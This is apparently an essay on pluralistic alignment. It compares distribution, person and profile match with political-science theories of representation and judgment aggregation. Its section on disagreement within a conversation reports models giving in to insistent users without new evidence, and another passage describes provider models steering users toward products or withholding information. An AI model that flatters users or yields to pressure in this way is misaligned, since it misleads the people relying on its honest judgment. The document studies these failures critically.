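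They also tried prediction-powered inference, which uses the model's errors on the 74 people to correct its averages for everyone else but doesn't change any simulated individual. After correction, all four prompting methods gave nearly the same averages, 2.11 or 2.12 for the false claims (the actual average was 2.04) and 3.07 to 3.09 for the true ones (the actual average was 3.13). This suggests that almost all of the information came from the 74 people rather than the language model, so such a comparison should include the small sample's own average as a baseline.

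Choi and colleagues also scored the best method within subgroups. Among the 215 conservatives, the relationship score was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the whole sample, and the correlation across people was 0.17 instead of 0.37. The relationship score for conservatives is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.65. Even so, a researcher who wanted to know which conservatives are most likely to believe false claims could not rely on the whole-sample result.

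## Representing a group as a whole or member by member

A legislature can match a country's opinions overall even if most of its members go against the wishes of their own districts. Early research on the US Congress, above all a 1963 article by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, compared individual members with the voters who elected them. In 1978, Robert Weissberg called this match between a legislator and their district "dyadic representation" and contrasted it with "collective representation", the match between Congress as a whole and the American people.

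Weissberg counted any agreement between legislators' votes and citizens' opinions as representation, whatever produced it. He argued that if a representative votes as a citizen would, the citizen may not care whether this was due to attention to their wishes or to chance.

### How errors cancel in a legislature

Take an invented country with four districts of equal size. Voters and legislators have positions on public spending from 0 (much less) to 100 (much more):

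| District | Voters' average | Legislator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| East | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| South | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| West | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Whole country | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Collective representation is perfect here, at least on average, although every legislator is 30 points away from the district's voters.

In a large legislature, members' errors are likely to cancel out unless most members err in the same direction. If n legislators make independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For the 435 members of the House of Representatives and a σ of 30 points, that is about 1.4 points. Weissberg concluded that citizens probably get better representation than Miller and Stokes's comparisons suggest, and that its quality may depend more on how institutions work than on voters' control over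 their own representatives.

The opposite failure can also occur when legislators decide by majority vote. Suppose 55% of voters support a bill in three of five equally sized districts, and 10% support it in the other two. If every legislator votes with the majority in their district, the bill passes by three votes to two, although only 37% of all voters support it.

Collective representation can benefit people whose own representative ignores them. A peanut farmer may gain from a legislator in another state who looks after peanut farmers there. But she can't vote that legislator out if he changes his mind.

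### Closeness and responsiveness

Christopher Achen's *Measuring Representation* (1978) distinguished several ways of measuring how well legislators fit their districts. One is proximity, the average squared distance between a legislator and the individual voters. If the legislator's position is r, and the voters' positions x have an average of m and a variance of s², then

average of (r − x)² = (r − m)² + s².

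The legislator can reduce only the first term, by moving closer to the voters' average. The second term measures how much the voters disagree with one another. A legislator at 50 matches every voter in a district where everyone is at 50. In a district where half the voters are at 0 and half at 100, the same legislator is still at the average but 50 points from every voter.

Achen also measured responsiveness, which is how much legislators' positions change as opinion changes from one district to another. Matsusaka (2025) calls measures of distance "congruence" and says that research on representation has not resolved which of the two kinds of measure to use. Suppose voters' average positions in three districts are 40, 50 and 60. Legislators at 60, 70 and 80 are perfectly responsive, and their positions correlate perfectly with the voters', but each is 20 points too high. If all three legislators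 were at 50, they would be an average of only 6.7 points from their districts' averages, but they would not be responsive at all.

A legislator can also agree with voters without following their opinions. Matsusaka (2024) found that state legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, but that their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. The results fit better with theories in which voters choose someone who already shares their outlook than with theories in which legislators adapt to voters to be re-elected.

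### Resembling people and acting for them

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes resembling people from acting on their behalf. In what she calls descriptive representation, a legislature represents the people by resembling them, much as a map resembles a landscape. For example, if a third of the population rents a home, about a third of the legislators should too.

Choosing legislators by lot would achieve this resemblance well, and Weissberg used random selection as a baseline for perfect representation. A large enough random sample would roughly match the population in how many people hold each opinion and how many hold each combination of opinions. But its members would have no district or voters to answer to, so there would be no dyadic representation in his sense.

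Pitkin objects to treating resemblance as the whole of representation because resemblance concerns legislators' characteristics, while voters can hold them to account only for their actions. Tenants could make up a third of a legislature and still neglect a bill on rents. A lawyer can act for a child without resembling her in any relevant way.

For Pitkin, acting for people means pursuing their interests while remaining responsive to them. A representative can disagree with them on some questions, but one who persistently goes against their wishes owes them a good explanation in terms of their interests. A legislator whose opinions perfectly matched the voters' could therefore still fail to act for them.

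Among the kinds of match used for language models, distribution match is similar to collective representation because it compares totals, and person match is similar to dyadic representation because it compares particular pairs. Profile match comes closest to descriptive representation by a random sample. None of these kinds of match measures whether a model acts on anyone's behalf.

### Moderate on average, extreme on the issues

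Political scientists often summarise a person's opinions by a single score from liberal to conservative and compare it with a legislator's score. Broockman (2016), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that this misrepresents many voters. He imagines a voter who wants to ban gay people from teaching in public schools, a very conservative view, and also wants open borders, a very liberal one. Together these views put the voter in the middle of the scale. A legislator who supports civil unions but not same-sex marriage, and wants some limits on low-skilled immigration, appears extremely conservative because both positions lean conservative. The score measures how consistently someone takes one side, not how far their positions are from the centre.

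He also gives an example with five voters and five issues. In this table, L is a liberal answer, C is a conservative one, and the score is the share of liberal answers:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | L | C | L | C | L | 0.6 |
| Voter 2 | C | L | L | L | C | 0.6 |
| Voter 3 | L | L | L | C | C | 0.6 |
| Voter 4 | L | C | C | L | L | 0.6 |
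| Voter 5 | C | L | C | L | L | 0.6 |
| Majority | L | L | L | L | L | 1 |

A legislator who always votes with the majority scores 1, so she appears far more liberal than any of the five voters. She could match their score of 0.6 by voting conservative on any two issues, but she would then oppose the majority on both, and her average agreement with the voters would fall from 60% to 52%.

Broockman uses the example to defend comparing voters and legislators one issue at a time, but it also shows a limit of that approach. The legislator who follows every majority agrees with each voter on only three of five issues, and no voter shares all of her positions.

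An earlier version of the article, in *Public Opinion and Political Representation* (Broockman 2015), reports a survey on 12 issues with seven answers to choose from on each. The two answers at each end were more extreme than the positions of most members of Congress from the party on that side. On a typical issue, about 45% of respondents chose one of these four answers and 18% chose the middle one. Yet most people's average across the 12 issues was close to the middle. People with moderate scores on a separate set of yes-or-no questions were no less likely to support extreme policies than people with extreme scores.

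Careless answers could also make people look inconsistent, so Broockman asked 515 respondents the same questions again. If each person's answers reflected one underlying ideology plus random mistakes, answers to the same question both times would correlate about as weakly as answers to different questions. The average correlations were 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different issues, so respondents really held many of their mixed opinions.

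Other political scientists think that many apparent moderates really are moderate. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, point out that a centrist would oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour and lowering it to $5, which gives one conservative and one liberal answer without any extreme opinion. Over enough questions, a centrist's answers should form a more predictable pattern than a mixture of unrelated views. Their statistical model sorted respondents into those whose answers fit a single liberal-conservative dimension, those with genuine opinions that don't fit it, and those who seemed to answer at random. Fowler (2022) reports that nearly three quarters of Americans fit the single dimension, and that most of them are moderates.

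In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object that this model classifies people as ideological too easily. People in the first category can have any position from liberal to conservative, but everyone in the second must have the same probability of saying yes to each question. The second category can therefore fit people who are conservative on economic issues and liberal on social ones, or people with the opposite combination, but not both groups at once. In a simulation with both kinds of voter, the model correctly classified one kind as not fitting the single dimension, but classified many of the other kind as ideological moderates.

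This objection seriously weakens the estimate of three quarters, but it doesn't show how many centrists there are. Broockman's seven-answer questions are more direct evidence because respondents could choose a centrist policy. The share who chose it would still depend partly on which policies he put in the middle.

### When majority answers contradict each other

No voter in Broockman's five-voter example holds all the majority positions, but a person could do so consistently. When questions are logically connected, the majority positions may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three councillors consider three statements: that traffic fumes exceed the legal limit (p), that if they do, the council should ban cars from the town centre (if p then q), and that the council should ban cars from the town centre (q).

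| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Councillor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Councillor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor's views are consistent, but the majority views taken together are not. Most councillors accept that fumes exceed the limit, most accept that a ban should follow if they do, and most reject the ban.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. It first attracted attention in law. In their example from the legal literature, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One of three judges finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. A majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable.

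The conflict can be even sharper, as in another of their examples, where three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so a two-thirds majority thinks each condition is met, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

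List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members equally, and treat all statements equally. No such rule can guarantee group judgments that take a side on every statement, are consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

The proof is short for three people. Suppose one accepts both P and Q, another only P, and the third only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. A rule that treats members and statements equally can depend only on the number of supporters, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because the rule must accept either a statement or its negation. It would therefore have to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a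 statement it rejected. The general proof covers any group of two or more.

Groups can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. They can vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows, but the employees would then make a sacrifice none of them wants. They can also let one person decide or leave some questions unanswered.

Leaving questions unanswered works if the group accepts only statements with enough support. With k questions, List and Pettit's threshold is more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than one member in k then rejects any given accepted statement, so even if different people reject each one, at least one real person's views match all the group's statements. But with ten questions, each statement would need more than 90% support, so the group might accept very few.

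List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that ordinary majority voting avoids the paradox under a condition called unidimensional alignment. The condition holds if members can be arranged in a line so that, for each statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers then match the middle member's views on every statement. Such a line is less likely to exist when people's views on different issues are more weakly connected, so the dispute over moderates bears on this question too.

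### Separate shares and a single voice

A speaker that gives the majority's answer to every question may therefore contradict itself, even if every member of the group is consistent. Choosing answers at random in the right proportions doesn't solve this. If a speaker draws each answer independently from the three councillors' shares, the probability that it accepts p, accepts "if p then q" and rejects q is (2/3)³, or about 30%. A speaker that picks one councillor and gives all of that councillor's answers will never combine those three answers.

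One reply is that readers need not treat the separate shares as a single speaker's opinions. If a newspaper reports that two thirds of the councillors accept p, two thirds accept "if p then q" and one third accepts q, all three figures can be true without contradiction because they describe overlapping sets of people. On this view, the mistake is to report the majority answer to each question as what the council thinks.

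List and Pettit's own account of the problem allows this reply. The groups they discuss, such as courts, promotion committees and political parties with a programme, have to form judgments together. A polling company doesn't, so it can publish the share of people who hold each view even when the majority views would be contradictory if one person held them all.

The reply is weaker when someone has to act on the answers or defend them as a whole. The council must either ban cars or allow them, and residents can reasonably ask for reasons that support the decision. The difficulty remains even when the questions come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. When the party votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises limit which answers it can consistently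 give.

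## Which kind of match pluralistic alignment should aim for

A chatbot is in the polling company's position when a user asks what a town thinks about car-free streets, and it can report several overlapping majorities without contradicting itself. It is in the council's position when a user asks whether the town should have them, because it has to give one person an answer that she may act on. Many arguments about what pluralistic alignment should aim for are convincing for one of these situations but weak for the other.

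### The case for matching the group's shares

The argument for distribution match has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On a contested question, the share of people who hold each view is a fact about the group.
2. A system that the whole group uses should not favour any view beyond its support in the group.
3. Therefore, the system should give each view as often as people in the group hold it.

The first premise is true of most survey questions, although the shares depend partly on the survey. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people can't choose a view they aren't offered. If the only options are yes and no, residents who want car-free streets with exemptions for disabled drivers have to pick one or the other, and the survey doesn't record their actual view.

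The second premise responds to a real problem, because a chatbot with millions of users could shift public debate if it always took the same side, and text-davinci-003 nearly always did. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that training on average human preferences obscures legitimate differences between individuals and groups, even though it may sound democratic.

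However, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises rule out a one-sided system but don't require different users to hear different sides. A chatbot could tell every user that 50% of residents want broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then give the case for each. This wouldn't favour any view beyond its support.

Giving different users different answers amounts to a lottery. With the shares above, a randomly chosen resident has a 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% chance of hearing her own view. If she asks twice, there is a 62% chance that the two answers disagree. She might benefit from hearing an opposing view, but she can't tell that the answer was picked at random. She may also get a weak argument, because the choice doesn't depend on what each argument says about streets.

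One reply is that lotteries are a fair way to share something indivisible, such as the last place at a school, and that they give minorities a chance that majority rule denies them. This reply is good when the system has a single vote to cast, but much weaker for written answers, which can include several views.

Another problem is that a view's popularity doesn't measure its merit. If some people believe that vaccines cause autism, a chatbot shouldn't tell the same share of parents that they do. Wu and colleagues argue that the population's distribution is often the useful target, and they give vaccination as an example because attitudes vary even where the medical evidence is clear. A health agency does need to know those attitudes to plan its messages, but that need justifies estimating the distribution, not answering patients in proportion to it.

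Supporters of distribution match can restrict it to questions of value, where people have no agreed way to judge which answer is better, but somebody then has to decide which questions those are. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, discuss a study in which many groups agreed that chatbots should prioritise factual accuracy. These researchers suspect that the same groups would have disagreed about which statements are facts.

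### Whose shares?

Matching a distribution of opinions also requires choosing whose opinions to match. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask whether they should be those of users worldwide, local communities, experts or historically marginalised groups. They add that opinions change over time and that inequality helps to shape them, so a model that copies them may reproduce existing exclusions.

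Counting countries equally or counting people equally can lead to very different targets. In the survey that Durmus and colleagues used, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians preferred a strong economy to a good democracy. For a system serving both countries, the target share would be 62% if the countries counted equally, and lower if each person counted equally, because more people live in the United States.

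Defenders can answer that every chatbot reflects somebody's views, and that naming a population at least lets others check the choice. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't settle which population is right. Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting views by expertise and equity as well as by how common they are, and showing users which groups contributed to an answer. The weighted result is no longer the population's opinion distribution. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state whether they are estimating people's views or deliberately reweighting them.

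Giving every view equal weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the weights depend on how someone divides up the views. If there are three views on car-free streets, and one of them favors exemptions, each gets a third of the weight. If someone splits that view into exemptions for residents and exemptions for deliveries, exemptions get half the total weight, even though nobody has changed their mind.

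Finally, accurate shares for the population can hide errors in its subgroups, as in the earlier example of the two reversed groups. Testers can check the subgroups too, but only if enough people in each have answered. Someone who defends matching the distribution can reasonably reply that this problem calls for better measurement. The lottery is a more fundamental problem, because it remains even when every subgroup's shares are right.

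### The case for fidelity to individuals

The rival argument is that only individuals hold values. A town has no opinion on bus lanes apart from its residents' opinions, and a chatbot helps people one at a time. To respect disagreement, then, the chatbot should be faithful to each user's values.

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue for representing people as individuals. They say that sorting people into fixed categories such as nationality or personality hides individual differences and risks stereotyping. They want systems to learn a person's values from what that person has said and apply them to new situations.

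Both premises need qualification. List and Pettit's courts and parties can have commitments that no single member holds, and a chatbot's help for one person can affect others. Leibo and colleagues point out that a user might train an assistant to use racist slurs in private, but once the assistant talks to other people, the norms of those people's group apply. They also consider it fairly easy for a society to tolerate one odd individual. It is much harder to get large groups to tolerate smaller ones they find unacceptable, and personalised assistants don't solve that problem.

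A practical objection is that fidelity to individuals needs intimate data. Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews, and Jiang and colleagues gave models up to 200 statements about a person's values. They took these from World Values Survey answers and had the models choose that person's answers to 39 other questions, with these results for the version that grouped similar answers together:

| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
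|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 value statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 value statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among other respondents | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Even with 200 personal statements, GPT-4o did slightly worse than giving everyone the most common answer. The method in the last row used other people's answers to the same questions, so the comparison isn't fair, but its result shows that the statements contained information GPT-4o had missed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Park and colleagues got much better results with Claude Opus 5.5. Users can also volunteer a few relevant facts instead of sharing a full record. Still, a company that asks for intimate data should be able to show how much the data improves its answers.

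Models with the same average accuracy can also differ in how evenly they represent demographic groups. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B and a version of GPT-4o both got 63.7% of answers right, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between groups, with an average standard deviation of 2.87 points compared with 1.94 for Llama. Individual fidelity should therefore be checked by subgroup as well as on average.

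### Fidelity or flattery?

A system that aims to match a user can end up telling her what she already thinks. Leibo and colleagues describe a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend as a joke and within six months had apparently become radicalised. They worry that a companion chatbot could have the same effect as the friend if it mirrored its user's prejudices, and that companies have a commercial reason to build such chatbots.

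Defenders can reply that a person's values differ from her current opinions. Suppose Anna supports a traffic scheme because she cares about clean air. An assistant faithful to this value would tell her if the scheme sent more traffic past a school. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), methods for aligning models with individuals often rely on passing preferences or imitate a user's style, without connecting either to the stable values that guide that user across situations.

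This reply is convincing, but it counts against using person match as the measure of success. If Anna's answer rests on a mistake about the traffic, the measure rewards a model for repeating her answer and penalizes it for predicting what she would think if she knew the facts.

The instability of people's answers raises a similar difficulty. A system that copied Anna's last answer would partly copy noise, but one that aimed for the stable part of her opinions might hold her to views she has abandoned for good reasons. Asking her at different times helps to separate noise from real changes of mind, and letting her see and correct what the system has inferred would help more. Neither step fully settles which of her views the system should represent when she is torn.

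The most serious objection is that knowing what every individual wants doesn't determine what a system for all of them should do. A council could know all 100 residents' values perfectly and still have to decide whether to close a street. Some researchers reply that fewer decisions need to be shared than it seems, because people can use different AI systems. Leibo and colleagues think it matters much less whether one system represents everybody if people can choose among many.

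Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) formalize this reply in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They model a market in which AI providers have their own interests. For example, a drug manufacturer's medical assistant might steer doctors towards the company's products. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, and each user then picks the model that serves her best.

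The result depends on whether providers can offer different models to different users. Suppose they can, and each user's interests are roughly a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of what the providers want from her. Then in every equilibrium (where no provider gains by changing only its own model), every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all providers share. But if each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which users learn almost nothing useful. A provider may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

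The theorem assumes that users can tell which model serves them best, which is hard with medical advice. Competition is also essential, because earlier work that Collina and colleagues discuss found that a single provider able to talk to each user privately can exploit them one by one. Collina and colleagues tested their condition on OpinionQA and found that it held approximately, but the "users" were demographic groups, so the result is weak evidence about individuals. The theorem also covers only decisions that users can make separately, which excludes closing a street.

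### Is personalisation a kind of pluralism?

Wu and Bodhwani want separate evidence for personalisation and for population-level pluralism because, in their account, personalisation concerns whether a response suits a particular user, while pluralistic alignment concerns how a system represents many people's preferences or keeps them accessible.

Others count alignment with individuals as part of pluralistic alignment. Jiang and colleagues call it "a maximal version of pluralistic alignment". One of them, Taylor Sorensen, also led the paper that introduced the three kinds of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats personalisation as steerable pluralism in which the model follows the user's own values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* describes group and individual alignment as two forms of the same project.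 *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also aims mainly for steerability, but towards group values, and reports distribution match as a "complementary lens".

This disagreement is partly about words. Perfect person match for a whole population would guarantee every other kind of match, so Jiang and colleagues' term "maximal" is accurate in that extreme case. But no current system comes close, and companies usually test personalisation on their own users, who may not resemble the population.

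But there is also a substantive difference. Suppose every resident had an assistant that understood her perfectly and never mentioned anyone else's views. The assistants would serve the residents well in one sense, but no resident would learn from hers that her neighbours disagreed, or why. If pluralism includes making other people's views accessible, perfect personalisation doesn't achieve it. Wu and Bodhwani are therefore right to ask for separate evidence, even if we accept the broader use of the word.

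### Whole outlooks as a third target

The joint distribution might seem to combine the advantages of both targets, because it records how common views are and which views the same people hold. A chatbot that kept to one resident's complete profile throughout a conversation would also usually avoid the contradictions that can arise from drawing each answer separately.

A chatbot that matches the joint distribution by drawing a whole profile still gives an ordinary user views picked at random, and this may be worse for her than drawing each answer separately. With separate draws, someone who asks ten questions will probably hear a mixture of views, whereas with a whole profile she may hear only one stranger's outlook, with each answer appearing to support the others. Matching the joint distribution makes sense for studying a population, but it gives an individual no reason to take the chatbot's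 advice.

Realistic combinations of answers would also leave out people's reasons. Two residents may both support car-free streets and oppose parking charges. One wants safer streets but thinks charges hurt the poor, while the other thinks car-free streets would help his shop but doesn't want to pay to park his van. Wu and Bodhwani note that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has recovered why they give it, and the same is true of matching combinations of answers.

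### When a group's shares become a stereotype

Essentialism about a group is the assumption that membership determines what a person is like. Accurate figures for a group's opinions can lead to this mistake when a system uses them to speak for an individual member. If 68% of older residents support more bus lanes, an assistant that treats every older user as a supporter is wrong about 32% of them. If it also explains the policy to them as something they already want, it is speaking for people who never agreed to the policy.

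One reply is that group shares are the best available forecast when a system knows nothing else about someone. A 68% probability is better than a guess of 50%, as long as the system doesn't treat it as certainty. But an assistant can usually ask its user what she thinks, which an election forecaster can't do with every voter. Once she has answered, her own words should count for much more than her age.

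Experiments by Jiang and colleagues give this remedy some support. When GPT-4o already had a person's value statements, adding demographic details brought no statistically significant improvement. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did improve with demographics, perhaps because it was worse at interpreting the statements. Developers may therefore be most tempted to use demographic labels with the models that are worst at interpreting what individuals say.

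Models can also invent differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether naming a group brings a model closer to that group's real answers:

Δ = (distance before naming the group) − (distance after naming it).

Suppose 62% of older residents support a measure and the model's default figure is 60%. If mentioning older residents in the prompt lowers the figure to 40%, the total variation distance rises from 0.02 to 0.22, so Δ is −0.20. The model has responded strongly to the label, but by moving toward a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want tests to include questions on which groups largely agree.

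Wu and colleagues state that their group personas don't imply that all members think alike. They use several perspectives per group, which leaves room for disagreement, but a model still invents those perspectives. Ratto and colleagues prefer to represent roles, such as clinician, hospital administrator and patient advocate, each with its own duties and sources of evidence. One advantage of roles is that people can check them against public responsibilities. But roles can also become stereotypes, and many disagreements, such as those about religion, have little to do with anyone's job.

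### Disagreement within a conversation

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that matching a population's views is not enough, because people encounter a model one conversation at a time. A user sees how the model responds to her own opinion, and chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

Suppose 60 of 100 residents favour car-free streets, 40 oppose them, and a chatbot agrees with every resident it talks to. It supports the streets in 60 conversations and opposes them in 40, so its distance from the town's split is 0. It would also get a perfect score for person match, even though it hasn't given anyone a reason to reconsider.

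Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to do three things when values are in dispute. It should acknowledge that a view is one among several (scoping), point out conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence (signalling), and change its position only for reasons, not because the user insists (repair). Their Pluralistic Repair Score is the average of S × G × R over a model's replies to pressure. S is 1 if the reply includes scoping and 0 otherwise, and G is scored the same way for signalling. R is 1 if the model gives reasons for holding firm or changes its mind for a good reason, 0 if it gives in, and in between for mixed cases.

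They wrote 198 two-turn conversations about health, money, politics and other subjects. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian, asks the model to agree, and then tells it to stop presenting both sides. The second message never contains new evidence. Three outside annotators scored the replies:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
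| Changes of position made for good reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average repair score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on disputed factual claims (0.34) and lowest on personal relationships (0.14), where there were fewer facts to rely on. These figures don't directly measure how often models fail. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it could be reasonable. The users never offered new arguments, so a well-behaved model would have had few good reasons to change its position. The conversations were artificial, and newer models may behave differently.

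Annotators initially disagreed often about which changes of position were principled, and agreement improved only after the researchers tightened the rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that such rules reflect somebody's idea of a good reason. Under a rule that requires published evidence, for example, a change of mind based on someone's lived experience would count as giving in.

Showing people disagreement may also do no good. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which exposing social media users to opposing views had no effect on polarisation, or increased it. Vishwarupe and colleagues could reply that they want disagreement to be visible whether or not anyone changes sides, and that a private conversation differs from a social media feed. But some requests don't call for a debate, such as when someone who has already decided how to vote asks where the polling station is.

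Vishwarupe and colleagues present the repair view as an addition to the other measures. It doesn't replace them, because a model can't point out a reasonable opposing view without evidence about what people think. But they do establish that comparing survey answers, for groups or individuals, can't show that a chatbot handles disagreement well.

### Estimating public opinion

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a system for estimating opinion, a tool for deliberation and a policy meant to be fair to the worst-served group can each have a different target. The choice is easiest for estimating public opinion. Someone who wants to know how many residents support car-free streets needs a system that matches the group's opinion distribution, and the shares within each subgroup if she plans to report those too. Leibo and colleagues likewise consider distributional pluralism especially important for simulating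 populations in social science.

The right evidence is a comparison with a new survey of the same population, on questions the model didn't see in training. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the survey's margin of error is about three points for a share near 50%, so a model whose estimate differs by two points may or may not be wrong.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on individuals could make the estimate of overall support worse. In the earlier two-group town, guessing each resident's view as accurately as possible gave an estimate of 50% support when the true figure was 60%. A planner might then abandon a policy that most residents want.

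### Advising one user

If Anna asks a chatbot how to vote in a residents' poll on bus lanes, its advice should fit her values and circumstances, be honest about the facts, and include other residents' arguments where they bear on her decision. Matching the town's distribution of opinion would be the wrong aim here. If 60% of residents supported the lanes, the chatbot would recommend voting no to 40% of users, whatever those users cared about.

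If a system predicts a group member's survey answers better than the group's typical answer does, that is some evidence that it understands her. It would be stronger evidence if she later said, after hearing the main arguments on each side, that the system's advice reflected what matters to her. Because a system could score well by flattering her, testers should also insist on a false claim to see whether it gives in, then offer a good new argument to see whether it changes its advice.

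### A simulated citizens' panel

A planner who wants 50 simulated residents to discuss a traffic plan needs profile match. If the simulation matches only the share of residents who give each answer to each question, the panel may include people with combinations of views that hardly any resident holds, and their debate could lead to compromises that no real group would want. Choosing simulated residents for person match alone could also fail, because the easiest people to predict may be those with typical views.

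Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage gap is a suitable test of the panel's starting opinions, but a small panel will leave some people's views unrepresented even if the simulation is perfect. If one resident in 50 holds a particular combination of views, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that nobody on a random panel of 50 holds it.

The discussion needs a separate test, because realistic opinions at the start don't guarantee realistic changes of mind. Researchers could give a real panel and a simulated one the same question and information, then compare the arguments made and how opinions changed. If simulated residents give in to insistence as readily as the models in the repair study did, the simulated panel may agree where real people would not.

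Even a very realistic simulation couldn't give a decision the authority of a real panel, since no resident took part. A planner can still use the simulation to find objections before meeting residents. Leibo and colleagues describe a use of language models that does involve people, in which a model drafts statements of a group's position from what its members wrote, and the members then criticise and rank them.

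### Writing rules for a shared assistant

Suppose a city runs one assistant for all residents, and 70% think it should discuss medication doses while 30% think it should refuse. Matching those shares would mean answering dose questions in 70% of conversations and refusing in the rest, a policy that no resident asked for. Letting each user decide might work for some rules, such as how formal the assistant should be. It can't work for rules that protect other people, because someone who wants help harassing a neighbour would switch the protection off.

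Accurate opinion shares give useful information to the people who write the rules, and combinations of views can reveal compromises. But neither kind of match is enough to determine which rule to adopt. A majority may want a rule that harms a small group, and Ratto and colleagues argue that pluralistic systems still need limits based on safety and rights. The rules must also be consistent with one another, which separate majority votes can't guarantee.

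*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied who rated a model's responses, the rating scale, and the method for combining conflicting ratings, and found that these technical choices changed the trained model's behaviour. A city that asks residents for feedback therefore needs to make such choices openly and explain them.

Leibo and colleagues compare some raters to jurors, who apply the law as the court explains it rather than the law they would prefer. On this model, residents' disagreements matter most when the city writes the rules, and the people who later check the assistant's answers should apply those rules even if they dislike them. The best evidence that the process works would be that residents who lost the argument still accept the process as fair and know how to get a rule changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a collectively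 written set of rules may not preserve the full range of disagreement. This can be acceptable, because the city needs one rule on medication doses, but the city should keep a public record of the objections for when it reviews the rule.
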